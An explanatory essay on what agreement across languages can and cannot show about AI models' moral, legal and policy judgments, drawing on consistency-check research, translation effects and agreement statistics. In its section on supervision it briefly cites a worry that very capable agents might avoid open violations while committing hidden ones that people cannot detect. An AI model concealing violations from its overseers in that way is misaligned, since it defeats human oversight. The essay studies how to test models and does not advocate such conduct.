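# What agreement across languages can and cannot certify about an AI system's moral and legal judgment

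## The test, and the supervision problem it is meant to help with

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text in many languages and will answer questions in most of them. People ask them about facts, but also about morals, law and policy, such as whether it is wrong to lie to protect a friend or whether a landlord may keep a deposit. Answers to these moral, legal and policy questions are normative judgments, meaning verdicts about what is right, permitted, owed or lawful. There is no agreed list of correct normative judgments to mark a model against. One check that doesn't need such a list is to give the model the same case in several languages and see whether its verdict stays the same. If the verdict is the same in every language tested, the model shows cross-lingual agreement.

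Models sometimes clearly fail this check. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a case in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when asked in English but supported them when asked about a standard Chinese translation of the same story.

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. In an invented case, a daughter declines to take her ageing father into her home and pays for a place in a care home instead. A tester asks a model in ten languages whether she did wrong, and it answers "no" each time.

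### Why the verdict is hard to grade

People disagree about cases like the daughter's, so a tester who wants an answer key has to choose whose judgments to use. Li and colleagues took one of their answer keys from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether the writer behaved badly. The voters condemned the writer in 53.6% of 847 cases, while the 13 models did so in 39.6% on average. The models could be lenient, or the voters, who Li and colleagues acknowledge are self-selected, could be harsh. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used three kinds of key: labels from English-language datasets, labels from Chinese annotators, and majority votes that speakers of each of six languages had given in their own language. The models scored best in Russian against the Chinese labels and in English against the other two keys.

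Basu, Kolari and Yu (2025), in *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities*, gave up on a human answer key because moral beliefs vary and they could not sample enough cultures. They wrote a rubric and had a model apply it on a five-point scale, but the scores depend on which model does the grading. When two other models regraded a random sample of the answers, one scored them 0.5 points lower on average and the other 0.6 points higher. The five models tested all scored between 4.49 and 4.99 on the moral questions, so the choice of grader may affect a score about as much as the model being tested.

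Waiting to see how things turn out is of limited help in checking moral and legal judgments. Nobody can say with authority whether a single move by a top chess engine was right, but the game at least has a result. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that legal decisions often lack even that. If a judge jails a suspect because a model predicts that he will reoffend, nobody learns whether he would have. In the care home case, people could know whether the father was happy there and still disagree about whether his daughter owed him a room.

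A system may also come to reason about ethics or law better than the people who supervise it. A verdict that seems wrong to them could then be the system's mistake or their own, and they could not tell which by inspecting it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises a version of this worry for legal compliance, warning that very capable agents might avoid open violations while committing hidden ones that people cannot readily detect.

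Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the idea to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 asked how to make limited human oversight sufficient for training a model, and to Bowman and colleagues, who in 2022 asked how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Proposed methods include giving a weaker overseer more computing power and having strong systems debate one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that these methods might not scale to superhuman systems, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

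The cross-lingual test could be another of these tools. It is a consistency check, which compares a model's answers with one another instead of with a known correct answer. It appeals to supervisors because someone with no settled view about the daughter can still count how many of the ten answers match.

### What "correct" could mean

A correct moral verdict might be one that is true whatever anyone thinks, in which case whole communities could be mistaken about the daughter. Or it might be the judgment a community's members would reach on reflection, in which case one answer can be right everywhere only if the communities happen to agree. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) uses a rough form of this communal standard, comparing the answers of 19 models, in more than 100 languages, with 40 million human responses from over 200 countries. Some philosophers deny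 that moral verdicts can be correct at all. Fluri and colleagues assume for their method that a right answer exists and is merely unknown, which those philosophers would dispute for moral questions.

Whether a legal verdict is correct depends on the place and date. Some countries require adult children to support their parents, and there, paying for the care home may well satisfy the duty. A lawyer can usually check the answer against statutes and rulings, although courts disagree on hard cases and higher courts overturn lower ones. Legal verdicts are the easiest of the three kinds to grade, provided the question names the country.

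Policy verdicts mix the two problems. Suppose the question is whether the state should make children pay towards their parents' care. The answer depends partly on predictions, such as whether families would pay and whether fewer old people would go without help, and partly on how much weight family duty deserves relative to the cost to taxpayers. Evidence can slowly correct the predictions, but it doesn't change the weights.

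### From one case to ten verdicts

A tester starts by writing the case, which has to include every fact the verdict depends on. Otherwise the model fills in the missing facts, and may do so differently in different languages. Basu and colleagues, for example, asked whether it is legal to drink alcohol at 18, which depends on the country, not the language. Qwen, a Chinese model, tended to answer such questions from Chinese law alone. In the daughter's case, a careful tester would state that the father can no longer live alone and that the care home is decent.

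Moral questions can have the same problem. Whether it is wrong to dodge a tax may depend on whether officials steal the revenue. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, put such cases to six models in nine languages. Cases that hinted at an institutional problem without naming it produced a wider spread between languages than ordinary personal dilemmas did. Cases that named the problem showed no clear difference from the personal ones. The direct comparison between the two wordings was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), so the evidence is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to suspect that testers can raise or lower agreement just by rephrasing a case.

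Testers then translate the dilemma, commonly by machine. A literal translation keeps the facts fixed but may read oddly. A localised one, with the family moved to Osaka or Lagos, reads better but is arguably a different case. *Geometry of Values* (2026) reports on English dilemmas translated into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese with Google Translate. It claims only to test robustness to a change of language, not whether a dilemma carries the same moral meaning in each culture.

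Somebody then has to check the translations, usually by translating a sample back into English and having native speakers read some of the text. Li and colleagues also scored the similarity of each pair of texts by computer, had two bilingual speakers look over examples, and repeated the experiment with a different translation system, which gave the same pattern. The repeat is probably the most useful check, because a pattern caused by one system's quirks should disappear with another.

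The tester now puts each version to the model, preferably more than once and in a fresh conversation each time. Models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a "no" on one run and a "yes" on the next. Powdthavee ran each version of each case 10 or 20 times on every model, with a planned total of 51,840 answers. Li and colleagues set the randomness to zero and asked once. Repetition requires more queries, but it measures how much a model's answers vary within one language, and without that figure a difference between two languages is hard to interpret. If the model answers "no" in 17 of 20 English runs and in 14 of 20 Swahili runs, the gap could easily be noise.

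Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the language of that reasoning can affect their verdicts. Li and colleagues varied it separately from the language of the story. Across nine models, on the Reddit cases, changing the language of the story moved the share of condemning verdicts by 3.46 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the reasoning moved it by 7.16 points. A tester who asks in ten languages while the model always reasons in English holds fixed the factor that had the larger effect in that experiment, and may well find more agreement for that reason alone.

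The model usually answers with a paragraph, which the tester has to reduce to a verdict. Basu and colleagues asked for yes, no or maybe; Li and colleagues forced a choice between two labels; Powdthavee took a rating from 1 to 5. Each reduction loses information. "No, but she ought to visit him every week" becomes the same verdict as a flat "no". If the tester takes the majority over 20 runs, 11 "no" answers in one language count the same as 20 in another.

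The test also needs a rule for handling refusals. Powdthavee excluded them (1.29% of the planned answers), and Li and colleagues dropped them along with malformed replies, which left between 762 and 847 usable verdicts out of 847, depending on the condition. Excluding refusals is reasonable when they are rare and evenly spread, but it hides cases where a model treats two askers differently by declining to judge the daughter in Arabic and clearing her in English.

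### Counting agreement

With one verdict per language in hand, the tester can count matches in more than one way. Pairwise match takes the languages two at a time and gives the share of pairs with the same verdict. Unanimity gives the share of cases on which every language returns the same verdict. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-ASIA*, use a single formula that covers both. For a chosen group size s, and for each question,

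consistency = (groups of s languages whose answers are all identical) ÷ (all groups of s languages),

averaged over the questions. Setting s to 2 gives pairwise match, and setting it to the full number of languages gives unanimity. The formula takes no account of whether any answer is right.

Pairwise match and unanimity can give very different scores. Ten languages make 45 pairs. If the system answers "no" in nine languages and "yes" in one, 36 of the 45 pairs match, which is 80%. A set of cases that all split nine to one would score 80% on pairwise match and zero on unanimity.

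Zheng and colleagues found a milder pattern with a multiple-choice benchmark about the cultures of eight Asian countries. The Singapore questions, one of which asks which local noodle dishes often come with prawns and lime, exist in English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Answers in English matched those in Malay on 64.2% of the questions, those in Tamil on 60.6% and those in Chinese on 55.2%. Even for the best model, answers in all four languages matched on at most 45%. The questions test knowledge, so these figures don't directly measure agreement on moral verdicts, but the same arithmetic applies there. If the figures all come from one model, they also show that its disagreements were concentrated on the same questions, because all four answers would have matched only about 21% of the time if English had matched each of the other languages independently.

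Adding a language can lower unanimity but never raise it, so a unanimity score from a four-language test is not comparable with one from a ten-language test. Pairwise averages are easier to compare across such tests.

Both measures run high when a model has few verdicts to choose from. With two possible verdicts and ten languages, even a five-to-five split leaves 20 of the 45 pairs matching, so pairwise match cannot fall below 44%. And if a model answers "not wrong" in 90% of cases in every language, any two languages will match 82% of the time even if their answers are otherwise unrelated. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa (for two answerers) and Fleiss' kappa (for more) correct for the matches expected by chance, given how often each verdict is used, so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Powdthavee had three models sort answers by style of reasoning, got a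 Fleiss' kappa of 0.492 against a planned minimum of 0.70, and did not run the planned test.

Two very accurate answerers will often agree simply because both are usually right. A stricter form of chance-corrected agreement is therefore more useful for judging what agreement is worth. It measures how much more often two answerers agree than two answerers of the same accuracy would by chance. Measuring this requires known-answer cases, whose correct answers somebody has established independently of the model, and the daughter's case is not one of them.

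In her case, the answers in all ten languages agree, so all 45 pairs match, the highest possible raw count. Suppose the tester did everything properly, checking the translations, repeating the runs and dropping no refusals. The question is what this agreement tells a supervisor who could not have graded any of the answers.

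## What disagreement between languages proves

Suppose the model had cleared the daughter in nine languages and condemned her in Swahili. A supervisor with no opinion on her case couldn't tell from these answers whether she did wrong. They could conclude that the model had made a mistake in at least one language if they accepted two assumptions about the test. Those assumptions fail for some of the cases people most want to check.

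### Finding errors without an answer key

Fluri and colleagues set out the general form of this argument in 2023. A tester looks for a relation P between questions that guarantees a relation Q between their correct answers:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

The x's are the questions and the y's are the correct answers, which the tester doesn't need to know. The tester asks the model questions that satisfy P and checks whether its answers satisfy Q. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong, because the correct answers would satisfy Q. For example, a football team cannot win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the group has made an error. The tester can't tell from the two numbers alone which is wrong.

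One violation proves an error, but finding no violations doesn't prove that there are no errors. Fluri and colleagues warn against trusting a model just because it passes simple checks. Software engineers use the same idea, called metamorphic testing, for programs whose correct output they cannot look up.

Fluri and colleagues tried it first on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays above human level. If a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning. They generated 200,000 such positions, applied random rotations and reflections, and recorded the largest gap between Leela's evaluations of each position, which run from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The gap exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 of them. They also compared Leela's evaluations before and after its own recommended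 move. In one position from a master-level game, Black's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after Leela's move. Random sampling rarely finds errors this large. A search that repeatedly altered positions to widen the gap found up to nine times as many failures.

The second experiment used forecasts, which nobody can check until the events happen. For 12.5% of questions, forecasts from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, differed by more than 20 percentage points between paraphrases of the same question. GPT-4 also predicted quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record, which can only fall. On 16% of these questions, its predictions moved the wrong way often enough to count as a strong violation. When Fluri and colleagues asked the identical question four times, random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they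 had found with paraphrases.

They also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by having it answer each question together with its opposite. Strong violations on pairs of opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but on paraphrases they rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. If that pattern is general, training a model to agree across languages may not make it more consistent in other ways.

The third test, of legal judgment, is the closest to the daughter's case. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then altered the records, for instance by adding earlier crimes. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The rate may be low partly because each record contained little information, and a model can apply a simple rule to a few facts quite reliably.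 A model that refused everyone bail would have made no such errors, and Fluri and colleagues note that the model's decisions are "not necessarily correct from a legal perspective".

A smaller model, trained on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, did worse when the case was reworded. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction. Paraphrasing the fact the model weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions but only 7% of its "violation" predictions.

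These rates describe models that are several generations old. Researchers have since run many checks of the same form using translation instead of paraphrase or rotation, usually without writing out P and Q. Writing them out is worthwhile because translation is a less reliable transformation than rotating a chessboard.

### What the inference needs when only the language changes

For the cross-lingual test, P is "these are the same question in different languages" and Q is "the correct verdict is the same for all of them". The tester therefore needs two premises: that the question means the same in each language, since otherwise P is false, and that the right answer doesn't vary with the language, since otherwise P doesn't guarantee Q.

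If both premises hold and only two verdicts are possible, the split between answers sets a minimum number of errors. When the daughter's ten answers split seven to three, either the seven are wrong or the three are, so the model has made at least three errors. A five-to-five split means exactly five errors, whichever side is right. By the same reasoning, if a model's English and Chinese verdicts differ on 20% of cases, one of the two is wrong in each of those cases, so its error rates in the two languages must add up to at least 20% and average at least 10%. The true rates could be far higher, because this calculation leaves out cases where both answers are wrong.

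Disagreement between languages doesn't show which language is wrong. When a model gives one answer in seven languages and another in three, whether the majority answer deserves more trust depends on what the seven languages have in common.

Random variation doesn't weaken the proof of error either. A model that answers "wrong" on one run and "not wrong" on the next about the same case has erred at least once. Randomness only makes it harder to tell whether the language caused the disagreement.

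### Whether the question means the same

Machine translation can change a case without making any obvious mistake. In their 2026 study, Li and colleagues used a model to translate Reddit dilemmas into Chinese, telling it to keep the style of a social media post and to adapt cultural references where appropriate. In one story, YouTube clips became videos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform, and a text message became a WeChat link. Readers of the Chinese version would reasonably assume the family lives in China. If a model judging the story then applies different expectations to that family, it may be responding to a difference the translation introduced.

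With the original translations, the models condemned the writer 5.6 percentage points less often on average in Chinese than in English. In a check using Google Translate, the drop was 2.6 points. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.188), and most models were still more lenient in Chinese, but some of the original effect could have come from the wording of the translations.

The same verdict can also look different because languages use "yes" and "no" differently. A Japanese speaker who answers "hai" (yes) to "Do you not agree?" normally means "I don't agree", while an English "yes" could mean either. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, tested how much this distorts the scoring of models. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages on up to 105 short moral stories. For replies that had to open with yes or no, they compared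 the result of applying a fixed rule to the opening word with another model's judgment of the whole sentence.

The reading of a reply's first word conflicted with the reading of its whole sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and in 31.3% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?". When Huang and colleagues had the conflicting replies to negative questions re-examined, the reading of the whole sentence held up in 93–96% of them. So a tester who scores only the first word after a negative question will record many disagreements between languages that the models' full sentences don't contain.

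Plain questions have a smaller problem of the same sort. Every model in every language leaned towards "no", whether the question was "was it right?" or "was it wrong?". Based on the average lean, asking the second question instead of the first would lower the share of condemnations by around 22 percentage points. The lean varied with the combination of model and language, so it can look like a moral difference between languages. Testers can correct for this by asking both versions and averaging the results, and by reading the sentence that comes with the "yes" or "no".

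### Whether the right answer stays the same

The second premise depends on what sort of question the tester asks.

Some moral claims are meant to be universal. Someone who says it is wrong to torture a prisoner for fun means that it is wrong everywhere, so the truth of the claim cannot depend on the language of the question. A model that affirms the claim in Swahili and denies it in English has made a mistake in one of the two languages, whether or not the claim is true.

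The right answer to a question about local conventions, such as whether a guest should bring money to a wedding or leave a tip after dinner, depends on where the event takes place. The language of the question is weak evidence of the location. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) give the example of Spanish, which could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. If the question includes the wedding's location, the right answer is the same in every language.

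In one case that Li and colleagues describe, a model guessed where a family lived. A couple who had lost their flat to medical debts were staying with the wife's sister, whose husband objected to the couple showering together, and the sister asked them to stop. In English, the model judged the sister to be in the wrong for adding a pointless restriction to the couple's troubles. In Chinese, it judged that she was not, partly because shared bathing can cause awkwardness in Chinese families. Nothing in the original Reddit post places the family in China. If that guess was wrong, the Chinese verdict rested partly on a factual error about the case.

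The test applies most cleanly to a legal question that names the country and the date. For example, whether French law obliges an adult child to support a parent doesn't depend on whether someone asks in French or Korean. The first premise may still fail, because some legal terms have no exact counterpart in another legal system, and a translator who picks the nearest local term may turn the question into one about a different rule.

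When a question doesn't name a country, different answers in two languages could both be right. Someone who asks in Japanese whether a landlord may keep a deposit is probably asking about Japan, while someone who asks in German probably isn't. A careful model would reply that the answer depends on the country or request the country's name, and either reply would be correct in any language.

A tester who poses the daughter's case may be asking what any daughter owes her father, what this daughter's neighbours expect of her, or what the law requires of her. Unless the text makes clear which of these is meant, a split verdict may show only that the model read the question differently in different languages.

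### What a relativist can accept

Cultural relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on a community's norms, is mostly a reason to state the case more fully rather than to reject the second premise altogether.

On one version of the view, the norms that count are those of the person acting. If the daughter lives in Osaka, the norms of Osaka determine whether she did wrong, whatever language a stranger uses to ask. A relativist of this kind can accept the premise once the case includes where she lives.

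On another version, the norms that count are those of the person judging. Naming Osaka is then not enough, because askers in Lagos and Lyon could reach different verdicts on the same daughter and both be right. The tester has to say whose standards the question is about, for example by asking whether she did wrong by the standards of most people in Lagos. The answer then no longer depends on the language. On either version, the language matters only as a clue to who is asking or where the daughter lives.

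"Wrong" and its nearest Chinese equivalent may not mean quite the same thing, so an English "yes, wrong" and a Chinese "no" need not contradict each other. For some moral terms, this is probably a good objection to the first premise. A tester can reduce the problem by asking a more concrete question, such as whether the daughter owes her father an apology.

Philosophers who deny that moral verdicts can be correct cannot treat disagreement between languages as proof of error in moral cases. They could still object that giving opposite advice to two people with the same problem is unequal treatment.

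Bilingual people may also judge moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language, according to psychological research that Li and colleagues cite, going back to a 2014 study by Costa and colleagues. This might explain why models trained on human writing judge differently across languages. But it doesn't support the second premise's critics. Someone who condemns an act in Spanish and permits the same act in English has contradicted themselves, and people don't usually conclude that both verdicts were right.

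### When identical answers are the error

Fluri and colleagues' framework allows Q to be a condition other than "the answers are the same". If a tester knows that the right answers differ, Q becomes "the answers differ", and a model that gives the same answer each time fails the test.

An 18-year-old may buy beer in Germany but not in Japan, so a model that answers "yes" for both countries is wrong about one of them. Naming the country in the question makes the error clear. If the tester instead asks in Japanese and in German without naming a country, a flat "yes" in both languages will probably mislead the Japanese asker, although "it depends on the country" would be fine. To use this version of the test, the tester needs to know that the two laws differ, but not which one allows the sale.

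Variation between languages does not prove good adaptation either, because the answers could differ on the wrong cases. A model that adapts to local conditions should vary its verdicts most where those conditions matter. In Powdthavee's experiment, however, verdicts varied no more between languages on cases that openly named an institutional problem than on ordinary personal dilemmas. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, similarly found that a model's civic and moral judgments varied with the language but did not preserve the differences that surveys find between countries.

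People who test medical AI can easily skip the question of which answers should differ. Bui and colleagues reviewed multilingual medical tests and found that most translate questions from one language and keep the original answers. Two, for instance, used translations of a Spanish medical licensing exam and kept the Spanish doctors' answers as correct in every language, without consulting doctors elsewhere. Studies that change a patient's demographic details and count any change in the answer as bias similarly assume that the answer should stay the same. Across this work, Bui and colleagues write, "consistency is assumed rather than proven".

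Medical advice can legitimately differ between countries. American guidelines on osteoporosis, the disease that weakens bones, assess fracture risk using bone density and a tool with about 10 variables. Guidelines in German-speaking countries use a tool that includes about 50 variables in addition to bone density, age and gender. In one study, a chatbot advised Indian women on sexual and reproductive health, and its advice lost points on a standard medical benchmark partly for omitting American federal law on breastfeeding. A model that gave the American answer everywhere would look perfectly consistent on such a benchmark.

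Bui and colleagues then asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should be the same in every language or should reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language. Among medical professionals, 53.7% chose the same answer in every language, compared with 61.2% of language technology researchers and 19.2% of anthropologists. Of the medical professionals in the United States, 57% preferred adapting the answer, while only 35% of those in Germany did.

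The survey offered a choice between two positions, so it couldn't separate disagreement about medicine from disagreement about how much a language reveals about a patient. Some respondents who chose adaptation might have accepted identical answers if the question had named the patient's country. Bui and colleagues also found no medical benchmark that separates items that should be consistent, such as how a drug works, from items that may properly vary, such as screening guidelines. Until someone separates them, a difference between languages on those tests is only a possible error.

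### How often verdicts still change

Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, gave five models 847 Reddit dilemmas in English and in Chinese. On posts whose writers Reddit voters had condemned, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, both Chinese models, condemned the writer over 20% less often in Chinese than in English. Claude Sonnet 4, from the American company Anthropic, appeared stable. DeepSeek R1 was both the translator and one of the judges, an obvious weakness that the paper acknowledges.

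That study compared overall rates of condemnation, which can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions. In their 2026 follow-up on the same posts, Li and colleagues counted the individual changes. The table gives their results for nine models that read and reasoned first in English, then in Chinese. The last column is half the share of changed verdicts, which is the lowest the error rate can be if both premises are true.

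| Model | Condemned in English | Condemned in Chinese | Verdicts that changed | Lowest possible average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 54.9% | 30.9% | 36.5% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 | 37.1% | 24.1% | 23.4% | 11.7% |
| Nemotron Nano | 27.5% | 21.5% | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-OSS | 33.0% | 28.8% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Magistral Medium | 46.3% | 38.5% | 19.7% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 43.4% | 31.3% | 17.4% | 8.7% |
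| Grok 4 | 34.4% | 28.8% | 16.9% | 8.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 35.3% | 40.9% | 16.2% | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 15.6% | 7.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4 changed its verdict on 15.6% of the posts, the fewest of the nine models, but its overall rate of condemning the writer moved by only 2.1 points. Roughly 9% of its verdicts went from clearing the writer to condemning them and roughly 7% went the other way, so the changes nearly cancelled out and the averages alone would make the model look consistent.

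The floors in the table are probably too high because the posts don't fully meet the premises. Few posts are likely to name a country, and the translations sometimes moved the story to a Chinese setting. Li and colleagues also told the models to think as native speakers of the language in use, which might encourage them to adopt a local point of view. When they asked for Chinese answers that applied English moral standards, the shifts shrank but didn't disappear. They asked each question once, so their counts also include any variation the models would have shown within a single language.

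Swiss referendums come closer to meeting both premises. The federal government publishes the same official information on each vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and every vote concerns the same country. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine leading models in all four languages to answer only yes or no on 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, while Mistral Large did so on 50%.

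Mistral's model took both sides of the same Swiss question on half of the 48 votes, and neither a foreign setting nor an unofficial translation can explain this. If each vote had a right answer, the model got at least 24 of them wrong in at least one language. The right answer in a referendum may depend on what the voter wants, though. German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland tend to vote differently on subjects such as welfare and relations with the European Union, so a model might take the language as a hint about what the asker wants from a policy. But the question was how to vote on a national law, not what French speakers would prefer. Voters would want to know if a model adjusts its answers to their likely politics.

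Newer models still judge moral stories differently across languages, though the differences are often modest. Huang and colleagues scored each story from 0 to 1 for how far a model's replies supported a given verdict, after averaging out the effects of wording. The same model's scores for a story differed by 0.10 on average between two languages, while two models' scores in the same language differed by 0.15. Every model condemned clear violations in every language, so scores for those stories varied little. A test made up mainly of such stories would find high agreement even for a model whose verdicts vary on contested ones.

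### Changed verdicts and changed tone

A model can also give the same verdict in two languages with different severity or tone. Most studies of cross-lingual differences report some mixture of changes in verdict, severity and tone, but only a change in verdict proves an error.

Differences in severity are the hardest to separate from differences in verdict. Li and colleagues estimated how much considerations such as harm, loyalty and fairness contributed to each model's condemnations. The ranking of these considerations was nearly the same in English and Chinese (average rank correlation 0.88), but the models' general readiness to condemn changed. The researchers conclude that the models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese. On a borderline story, a small shift of that kind is enough to turn "wrong" into "not wrong", and a forced choice between two labels makes it look like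 a complete reversal. The proof of error still applies, because the daughter either did wrong or she didn't. But developers may find a shifted threshold much easier to correct than a different set of values.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, is mostly about tone and emphasis. The company sampled 309,815 conversations in which people gave its Claude models subjective tasks, spread evenly over three models and the 20 languages most used on its service. It used Claude to label which of 339 values each reply expressed, then reduced the labels to four scales. Languages differed most on a scale from warmth to rigour. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more likely to be playful and to praise people's ideas, and most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it was more likely to challenge assumptions and ask for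 evidence.

These were different conversations between Claude and different people, so no relation P connects them. Anthropic adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, but that is a weaker control than asking the same question in each language. The four scales capture about 15% of the variation in expressed values. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that a Claude model also assigned the labels and that Anthropic could not entirely rule out language bias in the labelling. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know how much of the variation is desirable, since languages have different conversational customs.

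The differences the study found can matter to users even though they don't show that Claude contradicts itself. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. Claude could tell both that the plan is workable but encourage one and give the other a list of doubts, and only one of them might invest.

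To catch this, a tester has to record more than the verdict, for example by asking for a severity rating or having bilingual readers compare whole replies.

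## Why agreement shows independence from language and not correctness

A model that clears the daughter in all ten languages gets a perfect score on the test, but so would a model that condemns her in all ten. The two models can't both be right about her, so a perfect score doesn't show that a verdict is correct. A supervisor might still take it as a sign of correctness, much as people trust a sum more after doing it twice.

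A perfect score still shows something. What it shows depends on which things a translation changes and which it leaves alone.

### The argument step by step

The argument has four steps.

1. Putting the question in another language changes its wording and vocabulary, and may change which language-specific text the model draws on.
2. It doesn't change the model's weights, the bulk of its training text, its preference training or its developer's guidelines.
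3. If the verdict stays the same, it doesn't depend on the things that changed.
4. The verdict may still depend on the things that stayed the same, and nothing in the test shows whether those lead to correct verdicts.

On step 1, a model learns Swahili mostly from Swahili text, some of which contains opinions about ageing parents. A question in Swahili may lead it to draw on those opinions more than a question in English would. If the model instead handles a Swahili question much as it would an English translation, changing the language does little more than change the wording, and agreement rules out less than it seems to.

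On step 2, the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to its input, produce both the Swahili answer and the English one. In preference training, developers adjust the weights so that the model gives more of the answers that human raters, or models acting as raters, score highly. If the raters liked gentle answers to family questions, the model may have become gentler in every language. Developers also write guidelines on how the model should behave, which they may use in training or place ahead of each conversation. The story is also the same in all ten languages, so if the tester's draft describes the daughter sympathetically, faithful translations will too.

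Step 3 holds only for the ten languages tested. It also assumes that no two effects cancelled each other out. A harsh word in the Korean translation could push the model towards condemning the daughter, while something in its Korean training text pushes it towards clearing her. Using several translations in each language would make such a coincidence less likely.

Step 4 doesn't imply that the verdict is wrong. Training may have given the model excellent judgment about families, in which case all ten answers would be good. But a tester would see ten matching answers whether the model's judgment was good or bad. Agreement does remove one way for the verdict to be wrong, so it can justify somewhat more confidence. How much more depends on how likely a language-specific error was to begin with.

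### Newspapers, interpreters and scales

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein described a similar mistake in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 265, someone isn't sure he has remembered when his train leaves, so he checks by picturing the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that the pictured page is only another memory, which could also be wrong. He writes that justification "consists in appealing to something independent", and compares the man's check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure a story in it is true.

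The remark is part of Wittgenstein's longer argument that nobody could have a language only they could in principle understand, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* summarises. The comparison also works well outside that argument, though Wittgenstein wasn't giving general advice about evidence.

If one copy of a newspaper has a smudged line, a second copy will show what the line should be. But if the reporter got the story wrong, every copy will contain the mistake. In the cross-lingual test, a mistranslated clause in the Swahili version is like the smudge, and a bias from preference training is like the reporter's mistake.

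The newspaper comparison is a little misleading, because a printer makes the copies identical on purpose, while the model works out each answer afresh and could have given a different one. A closer comparison is a judge who speaks only French and hears the daughter's case ten times, each time through a different interpreter and with no memory of the earlier hearings. She clears the daughter every time. This is good evidence that no interpreter distorted the case enough to change the outcome, but it is little evidence that she is a good judge. Someone who heard only the ten interpreters announce the result might think that ten judges had ruled.

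A model's languages may do more than translate its verdict, since the language it reasons in can affect that verdict. If a model reasons in each language and still reaches the same verdict, the agreement is stronger evidence that the verdict doesn't depend on language than it would be if the model always reasoned in English. But the verdicts all come from the same model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that they are correct.

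The third comparison is a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high. Someone who steps on it ten times gets ten matching readings, and switching the display from kilograms to pounds doesn't remove the error. The owner can't find it from these readings alone and has to weigh something whose weight they already know, such as a ten-kilo dumbbell. Cases with known answers can test a model in the same way, although passing them wouldn't guarantee that the model is right about the daughter.

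### Reliability, validity and objectivity

People who design psychological and educational tests distinguish reliability from validity. A test is reliable if it gives the same result under equivalent conditions, and valid if it measures what its designers mean it to measure. A scale that is always wrong by the same amount is reliable but not valid.

Cross-lingual agreement is evidence of reliability. Test designers use a similar check, called parallel-forms reliability, when they give people two equivalent versions of an exam and compare the marks. The marks could be nearly identical even if the exam were a poor measure of what it was used to judge, as an exam on the rules of chess would be for choosing surgeons.

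A scale that gives different readings for the same person must be wrong at least once, but a scale that gives the same reading every time can still be wrong every time. Similarly, if an AI system gives conflicting answers to the same question in different languages, at least one answer must be wrong, but agreement across languages doesn't show that the shared answer is right.

The word "reliable" can be confusing. A developer who reports that a model is "reliable across 20 languages" may mean only that its answers match, but readers could easily think the answers are good, because in ordinary speech a reliable adviser is one who is usually right.

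Objectivity is a third property. *Objectivity as Independence* (Reutlinger, 2021) distinguishes the objectivity of things that exist whatever anyone thinks from the objectivity of evidence that doesn't depend on who gathered it or how. Ten matching answers don't help settle whether moral facts exist independently of people. They bear only on the objectivity of evidence, and only in part.

Reutlinger defines A as independent of B if A would hold whether or not B did. From this he concludes that a result is always independent of something in particular, that independence requires a list of alternatives (a "contrast class"), and that one result can be independent of more things than another.

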